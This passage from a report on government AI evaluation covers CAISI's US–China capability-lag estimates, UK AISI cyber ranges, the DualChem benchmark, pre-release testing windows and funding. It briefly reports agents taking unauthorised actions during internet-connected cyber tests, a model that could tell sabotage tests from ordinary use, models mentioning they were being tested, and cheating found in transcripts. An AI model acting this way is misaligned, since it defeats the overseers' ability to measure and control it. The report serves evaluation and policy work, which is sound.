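CAISI plots the scores against release dates and draws a straight trend line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro also performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

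A model's lag in months is its gap in points divided by the number of points the frontier gains per month, and that pace varies. If GPT-5 scored about 800, like DeepSeek, the frontier gained about 200 points in the roughly six months before Opus 4.6 was released and scored 999. It gained another 260 within about two more months, when GPT-5.5 reached 1,260. The 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score could therefore mean a week or most of a month, depending on which pace applies.

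The eight-month figure is the age of GPT-5, the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro matches. It would have been the same if an American company had released a far stronger model the next day. It is also a poor forecast of how long DeepSeek needs to catch up, since that depends on both sides' future progress.

By the same measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and about four months behind on cyber tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6. The gap shrank from eight months to six in ten weeks, but some of this apparent progress may come from the change of tests, because CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

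### Objections and replies

Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation focused on the private tests. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian version of an article from the news site Decrypt, objected that two of the nine tests were closed, that the gap was widest on those two, and that outsiders could not reproduce the result. Its example was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 was widest, but CAISI calls that test public, so outsiders can run it. The reproducibility complaint still holds for PortBench and ARC Prize's hidden puzzles.

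CAISI replies that it fixed its list of benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them by their results, which rules out one obvious way to rig a comparison. The overall score uses the whole list, but one of the report's charts sets the tests that DeepSeek had reported beside only those CAISI tests on which DeepSeek lagged.

Hidden tests are also the best available way to detect whether a developer has tuned its model to public ones, and a model that does well on public tests but badly on hidden ones deserves suspicion. But tuning is not the only explanation for DeepSeek's results. Its worst result was on a public test, and CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench both require long stretches of independent work. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker at hard agent tasks, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek had tuned it to the easier ones.

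The choice of weights probably matters more than secrecy. CAISI weights all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain. If only the nine current tests counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each make up a fifth of the score and PortBench a tenth, so half the score would come from the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points in a plain average of the nine percentages and by 20 points when the domains are weighted equally.

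Weighting each domain equally is reasonable, because otherwise three similar mathematics contests would count three times as much as the only cyber test. But the overall score is of little use to someone buying a model for mathematics.

The single score also assumes that one kind of ability explains success on every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind it in hacking, so no single number describes it well. This is again the problem of the undefined measurand. CAISI chose its version of item response theory because it is the simplest and predicted results well. A more elaborate version would also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, and the model's overall and cyber lags differed by two months, which the combined score alone would not show.

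Changing the reasoning effort or the prompt can shift scores by as much as the gaps between models. CAISI ran DeepSeek and its American rivals at very high reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence of how the models compare in cheaper everyday use. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit. In the GLM-5.2 report, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, while the five models in that report's main table were at most 3.7 points apart on any of the contests. Using one harness for every model keeps the conditions equal, but some models may not perform their best in it.

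### Price

CAISI also compared costs. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The critics objected that this reduced the American frontier to one small model. GPT-5.4 mini had an overall score of 749 against DeepSeek's 800, with overlapping margins of error.

DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% dearer. The reason for the spread is partly in the price list:

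| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input that the service has stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If an agent reads 50,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million stored ones and writes 20,000, DeepSeek would charge about 19 cents and OpenAI about 28. If a user instead submits a new 100,000-token document and gets a 2,000-token reply, DeepSeek would charge about 18 cents and OpenAI about 8.

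The filter probably made DeepSeek's price advantage look smaller, because it excluded Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are much more expensive. The comparison can help a buyer find out whether an American model of similar quality costs less, but not whether the best American model is worth the extra money. It also covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the money either model spent on tasks it failed.

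### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI independently tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and put it four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The model, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tests of particular skills and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. The range therefore reflects how much earlier those two Claude models came out. UK AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

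Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). NIST estimated the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

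| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
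| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some of the spread is real, because GLM-5.2 was newer than DeepSeek V4 Pro and did better on several tests. Some comes from the tasks, since a model may be only a little behind at solving a security puzzle but much further behind at carrying an attack through dozens of steps. The definition of the frontier also varies. CAISI's May chart covered publicly released models, while the July report included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Matching a model to an earlier one also gives an estimate only as precise as the spacing between releases. A difference between four months and six is too small to show that either evaluator is wrong.

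Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. CAISI's May chart showed it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* countered that it had stayed fairly steady on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The two use different tests and scales, so both charts could be accurate. The index's mix of tests also changes. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had recently added. It put the possible gap at up to nine months, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six, and suggested that tighter American chip controls were one cause.

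### Kimi K3

The most cautious use of the scale came in July, when the British and American centres tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot had published the weights. The centres ran only selected cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

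Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. CAISI's own report, six days earlier, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, so scores for the same model on the same test can differ by almost three points.

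The centres still put Kimi K3 on the overall cyber scale, using those 41 tasks alone. Item response theory allows this because the centres already knew from other models' results how difficult the tasks were. UK AISI and CAISI warned that the margin of error was wider than for the other models, whose scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Even the wider margin doesn't account for the possibility that a model is better or worse at attacking one browser component than at the rest of hacking. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

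## Where public evaluators do well on frontier models: cyber, biological and chemical tests

Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps in The Last Ones, a UK AISI test set in a simulated company network. The test measures whether a model can break into that network and reach a particular database, whereas CAISI's overall scale combines hacking, mathematics and software into one number. Such a narrow test recovers much of what made NIST's older evaluations work. Unlike most other testers, governments can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and attacks, models without their usual safeguards, and the standing to call in specialists from several agencies.

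### An attack in 32 steps

The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must reach the protected database and take the data. UK AISI built the network with a route through it, so it knows each step of the attack and can check whether the model has completed it without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

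*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and gives partial credit for each one the model reaches. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, so the agent has to condense its earlier work. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from later in May, reports 3 of 10. By then UK AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which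 succeeded in 6 of 10.

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance would still have split their nine successes by a margin of three or more about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the newer version was better. Better evidence came from Cooling Tower, a second range built around the systems that run industrial equipment. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

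Cooling Tower also shows that a failure can be easy to misinterpret. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before it had a real chance to attack the industrial ones. UK AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Test results also depend on the token limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

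### Short puzzles and a ceiling

UK AISI also has shorter hacking puzzles that each test a particular skill. It uses them to estimate a cyber time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. With any single model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on one release. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

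By May the puzzles were nearly too easy to show how wide that margin was. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI capped each puzzle at 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable between models and partly because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. The estimates therefore understate what the models can do with a normal budget, and rest on a handful of long tasks for which UK AISI had few human timings.

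### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies use, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, with instructions to attack. UK AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. This time UK AISI planted no route to the target, and the NCSC's review found no complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's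 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Two models solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened cyber range, and UK AISI announced the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

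| Model | Completed runs that reached the target | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so the result for GPT-6.2 Astra is much firmer than any from ten mixed runs on The Last Ones. But OpenAI's newest models reached Zero Energy's ceiling the first time UK AISI used it. Because both Astra models always solve this range, it can compare them only by time and cost.

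UK AISI called the findings a floor rather than a ceiling, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is right about effort, because a bigger budget, a better harness or a human helper could improve the results. It is less clearly right about difficulty, because the range was easier than the one UK AISI designed. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, so they skipped a stage they were meant to face. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Nobody yet knows how much these shortcomings mattered. UK AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

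Zero Energy also had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Irregular, a private evaluator, had measured something closer to that. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. UK AISI and Irregular used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

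Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. This is a good example of how a government can use a test. UK AISI measured the capability, and an agency that already advises companies on security turned the result into instructions. The advice was not new, as Haigh acknowledged, and it would have been sound even if the models had failed, but the test gave companies a reason to act on it quickly.

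### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Realism can make these tests dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access in its July cyber tests because real attackers have it. After the unauthorised actions that followed, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) lists the three changes it had promised before resuming those tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By then it had resumed most of its testing. The NCSC helped with the work, which is another advantage of being part of government. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This protected outsiders but also removed tools and information that a real attacker would have, so a safer test may underestimate what a model could do.

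### Secret knowledge and the TRAINS Taskforce

A model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons is harder to test in public than its ability to hack. A tester has to know which methods work to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a weapon, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. In a classified test, a weapons specialist can compare the model's answers with what the government knows.

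The US institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring such specialists together. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from across government regularly give CAISI feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST.

The public knows very little about what these tests have found. When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not name the models or give any results. The total does not show how many covered biology or chemistry, or how thorough each was. The biological results in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report measured the model's safeguards and revealed little about how useful its answers would be.

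Evaluators have good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, since publishing them would help the people the tests are meant to stop. They have less reason to withhold general conclusions. For example, a statement that a model gave expert testers no help beyond what they could find in textbooks would not reveal how to make a weapon.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to impose the export controls that took an Anthropic model offline in 2026, although CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. If so, the ban was short or incomplete, because the GLM-5.2 report came out in July.

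### DualChem

In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the US centre. The two had signed an agreement in 2025 to do joint research and development. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on topics including molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise and refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions that both a legitimate chemist and someone planning a poisoning might ask, so the right response depends on how the benefits of answering compare with the risks.

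Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the best models were better than the typical one on questions of this kind.

The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer when the risk was low and the benefit high, but the researchers found no such pattern.

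These figures all come from Scale, which sells testing services to governments and companies and hopes to build more benchmarks like this one. They do not show how much uplift the models would give a novice, although Scale described measuring this as one of its aims. A model could be right 67% of the time and still give little uplift if novices could find the same answers online or could not carry out the instructions. Answering a dual-use question is also not necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask one may have good reasons.

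Scale did not publish the questions, so that models could not have trained on them. Testing any closed models among the 30 would still have sent the questions to their developers' servers, unless Scale had a special arrangement.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Tests of safeguards can change a product more directly than tests of a model's abilities. A single working bypass proves that a filter has a flaw, without any argument about sampling or validity, and the developer can retry the bypass after fixing the filter.

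In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led OpenAI to make engineering changes or retrain its filters. Anthropic wrote the same month that one attack found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards.

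According to Transformer, the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI has more staff and far more money, which may be enough to explain the difference. But developers write the system cards, and classified findings would probably not appear in them, so the lists are an uncertain guide to how many problems each centre found.

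For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external testing and repair, as well as tests of whether the model still resists attacks found in earlier rounds. If that works as described, a weakness that a government tester reports once can improve later models too. OpenAI does not say in that account which repairs followed government tests. The evidence that developers fixed the reported flaws comes from the developers. Publishing the results of a government retest after each repair would make that evidence much stronger.

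## Testing time against release speed

When testers report a weakness before launch, the developer can repair it before outsiders can exploit it. Government tests are therefore most useful in the last weeks before a release, but testers often get only a few days. New models also appear faster than most public programmes can report on them.

### Two clocks

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to mid-2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

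This is a rough measure of how fast models go out of date. It leaves out models that never lead, including the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI assesses. The gaps between successive leading models have also shrunk, so a report on last month's best model may describe this month's fairly well.

| Programme | Its clock | Length in seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | One round a year | 7.4 |
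| FRTE | One submission per developer and track every four months | 2.5 |
| AITE | A queue with no stated waiting time | Unknown |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 22 days from release to finished assessment, 31 to publication | 0.4 and 0.6 |

FRTE's interval exists to protect the hidden photographs, and the testing itself takes much less time. In NIST's similar fingerprint test, NEC's June 2026 entry took two weeks from submission to completion. AITE's pace is harder to predict because NIST (2026) commits only to testing models in the order they arrive, "as capacity allows".

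CAISI is the fastest of the four. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it before the end of the month. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing the evaluation. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so GLM-5.2 remained the company's newest model for between two and six weeks after the report came out.

### Days before a launch

CAISI could start testing those models only when they were released to the public. Both centres have had earlier access to closed American models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries deserve some caution. Many other tests have no published duration. The last row of the table comes from a newspaper report.

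| Model and launch date | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour) |
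| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

The European Union's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had GPT-5 for 20 business days before launch. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 five business days before launch and spent three business days on Opus 4.6. Testers may also spend the first day or two of access getting the model to run properly, which leaves less time for testing.

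Apollo Research has been the most explicit about what evaluators cannot do in a short testing period. It received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected designing experiments for it to take a significant amount of time.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and found initial evidence against this tendency in a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The testers used a limited set of scenarios and did not test other ways the model could cause harm. More time would have allowed more scenarios, but it might not have removed the other weakness UK AISI reported, which was that the model could tell the sabotage tests from ordinary use when asked.

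Short windows also leave little time to fix mistakes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that longer windows let evaluators design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. The problem is worse for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range. A tester with three days could start twelve runs at once, but if all twelve shared a setup fault, a second batch would finish after the deadline.

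Testers can work quickly when they have the tests ready. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But UK AISI has no guarantee of early access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations received the model. TNW, which covered the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, had not verified it independently, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

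### How quickly a benchmark fills up

Even if testers work faster, they still need questions that leading models sometimes get wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it cannot distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, saturated 14 months after launch. The best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Part of the rise may reflect a better answer key, though hardly most of it, because in June 2026 Epoch had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 had 43 problems, and Astra solved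 42 of them, so a stronger model could beat it by one problem at most.

CAISI's points scale helps to explain such short lives. Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally difficult, and the test is useful for models that solve between 10% and 90% of them. The odds of success at 90% are 81 times the odds at 10%, so the useful range in points is:

400 × log<sub>10</sub>(81) = 763 points

The American frontier gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 a month. At that pace it would cross the whole range in a little over 13 months. A test whose tasks vary widely in difficulty stays useful for longer, but fewer of those tasks distinguish the leading models at any one time.

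Building a replacement can take longer than that. Scale AI and the US centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and released its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop. They probably did other work during those 20 months. When DualChem was released, the best model already scored 67% on it. UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models reached its ceiling on first use.

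### Rolling tests and automation

One response is to keep a set of tests ready and run each new model through it on arrival. FRTE has worked this way for years. For language models, the most useful tool is Inspect, which UK AISI released as open source in 2024 and which CAISI also uses. A test written in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. An evaluator can often test another model by changing little more than the model's name.

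This is largely why UK AISI and CAISI could publish a cyber assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, using tasks they already had. NIST wants AITE to be fully automated eventually but has not said when.

Automation removes little of the work that depends on people. Experts still have to test whether models give dangerous help with biology, and someone has to check transcripts for cheating, which changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 24. Rolling tests of closed models also use up secret questions, because a government that reuses its best cyber tasks every seven weeks will soon have shown them to every large developer several times.

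### Testing before the model is finished

Developers start testing models before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes evaluating several snapshots of the model from different points in training. Some had received broad safety training, while others had safeguards and harmlessness training removed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches outsiders. Government testers given access at these earlier stages could have weeks with a model instead of days.

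CAISI and UK AISI tried to break several successive versions of the filters that Anthropic was developing for models such as Opus 4 and 4.1 before it deployed them, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. When they tested the last version, they already knew how the earlier ones had failed.

The drawback of testing an early snapshot is that it is a different model from the one the public gets. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.5 did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, and it counted the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test. Suppose one snapshot scores 40% in biology and 60% in hacking, and another scores 55% and 45%. The assessment would record 55% and 60%, though neither snapshot achieved both. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating danger, but it would be a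 poor way to compare two companies' models, because a developer that tested more snapshots would tend to get higher scores.

Early snapshots of a model are most useful for preparation. The tester can use them to fix its software and find out which tasks are too easy, then save the final days for checking whether the finished model differs from the snapshots.

### A minimum notice period

Governments could also require developers to hand models over earlier. The American order of June 2026 comes close to the European figure on paper, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days. But its framework is voluntary and allows access for "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer five days and still comply. The 30-day limit was a compromise between the 90 days officials first proposed and the 14 that technology companies asked for, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful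 AI models with new executive order*. The government also gets no power to stop a launch if testing is unfinished when the time runs out, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Outside assessors would have to do their work within the same 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres to do it. It concedes that adding them would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

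The strongest objection to testing before release is the delay. Twenty business days of testing takes four weeks, which is more than half of the median lead on Epoch's index, so a company that waits while its rivals don't could lose much of its time at the top. Charnock and colleagues add that developers must assign staff to oversee long evaluations. The competitive disadvantage would be far smaller if the rule applied to every company, since a uniform four-week delay leaves the order of launches unchanged. It would also shrink if the testers worked while the developer ran its own final checks. Neither argument helps much under a voluntary scheme, because only the companies that take part are delayed.

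Evaluators could at least match their testing effort to how much a model has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses the new model against a standing report on the risks of all the company's models, and concludes that the new model does not go beyond the most capable of them. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving evaluators basic access for minor updates and much deeper access when abilities jump. A public centre could likewise reserve its long tests for perhaps two or three models a year. It would need early results to choose them, and at present developers usually supply those results.

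### Testing models already in use

After release, the government does not need advance notice, and it can test the version people use for as long as it likes, so it may find things that a few days of testing would have missed. UK AISI has written that an independent evaluation can provide a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. Testers can keep repeating evaluations after release.

Testing a closed model after release can still lead to repairs, because the developer controls the service and can change its filters quickly. However, the tester loses the period when safeguards can still change before anyone depends on them, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes. A tester without special access also faces the public product's filters and usage limits, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically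 meaningful result. With an open-weight model, testers have the weights and unlimited time, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Questions that outlast a model

A slow test can be valuable if it answers a question that will still matter after the model is replaced. Researchers were still using TREC's 1992 collection to measure improvements in search five years later. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition showed that a single threshold could produce very different false match rates across groups, and that finding didn't depend on which company led the rankings that month. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 still describes that model after GLM-5.3 appears, and anyone can download the older weights.

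Evidence that a model can do something also stays useful after newer models are released. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which showed that AI systems could do this. Later releases could not overturn that finding, so a security agency could plan around it even if it received the result a month late.

Evidence that a model cannot do something goes out of date much sooner. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but a company can rely on that result only until a stronger model, a better harness or a larger budget comes along. Officials rely mainly on such negative findings to decide whether a release is safe, and they have to decide by a particular date. Findings about safeguards also go out of date quickly, since a developer may replace the filter a week after the test.

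The answers to some lasting questions also change quickly. CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones fell from eight months to six within ten weeks. A yearly report could track such a trend over a decade, but a minister choosing export rules in the spring would be relying on last year's estimate.

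## Pay, budgets and purchasing rules

Experts need months to build tests that stay useful for years, and UK AISI can afford far more of them than CAISI. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer, while UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

### Two budgets

Congress supplied two-thirds of the $15 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the spending agreement for the 2026 fiscal year, which gave NIST $1.85 billion. The agreement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million, about half of one per cent of NIST's budget, for CAISI's work.

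The other third is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. Federal agencies normally use the fund to replace old computer systems. A loan is an awkward way to pay for a permanent job because the money runs out and has to be repaid.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. That puts UK AISI's budget at about $80 million, which roughly matches the $90 million from Transformer's figures (six times $15 million), so the true figure is probably between the two. The ratios differ mostly because only Transformer counts the loan.

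If UK AISI has six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, it spends less than twice as much per employee. Some of that extra spending will go on computing and contractors, so UK AISI's advantage over CAISI is mostly its larger staff.

### Pay

US law caps the salaries of most federal staff at just under $200,000 in 2026. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000), including an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research posts that year commonly started above $300,000, not counting shares. A researcher who left such a post for either government would lose at least a third of their salary.

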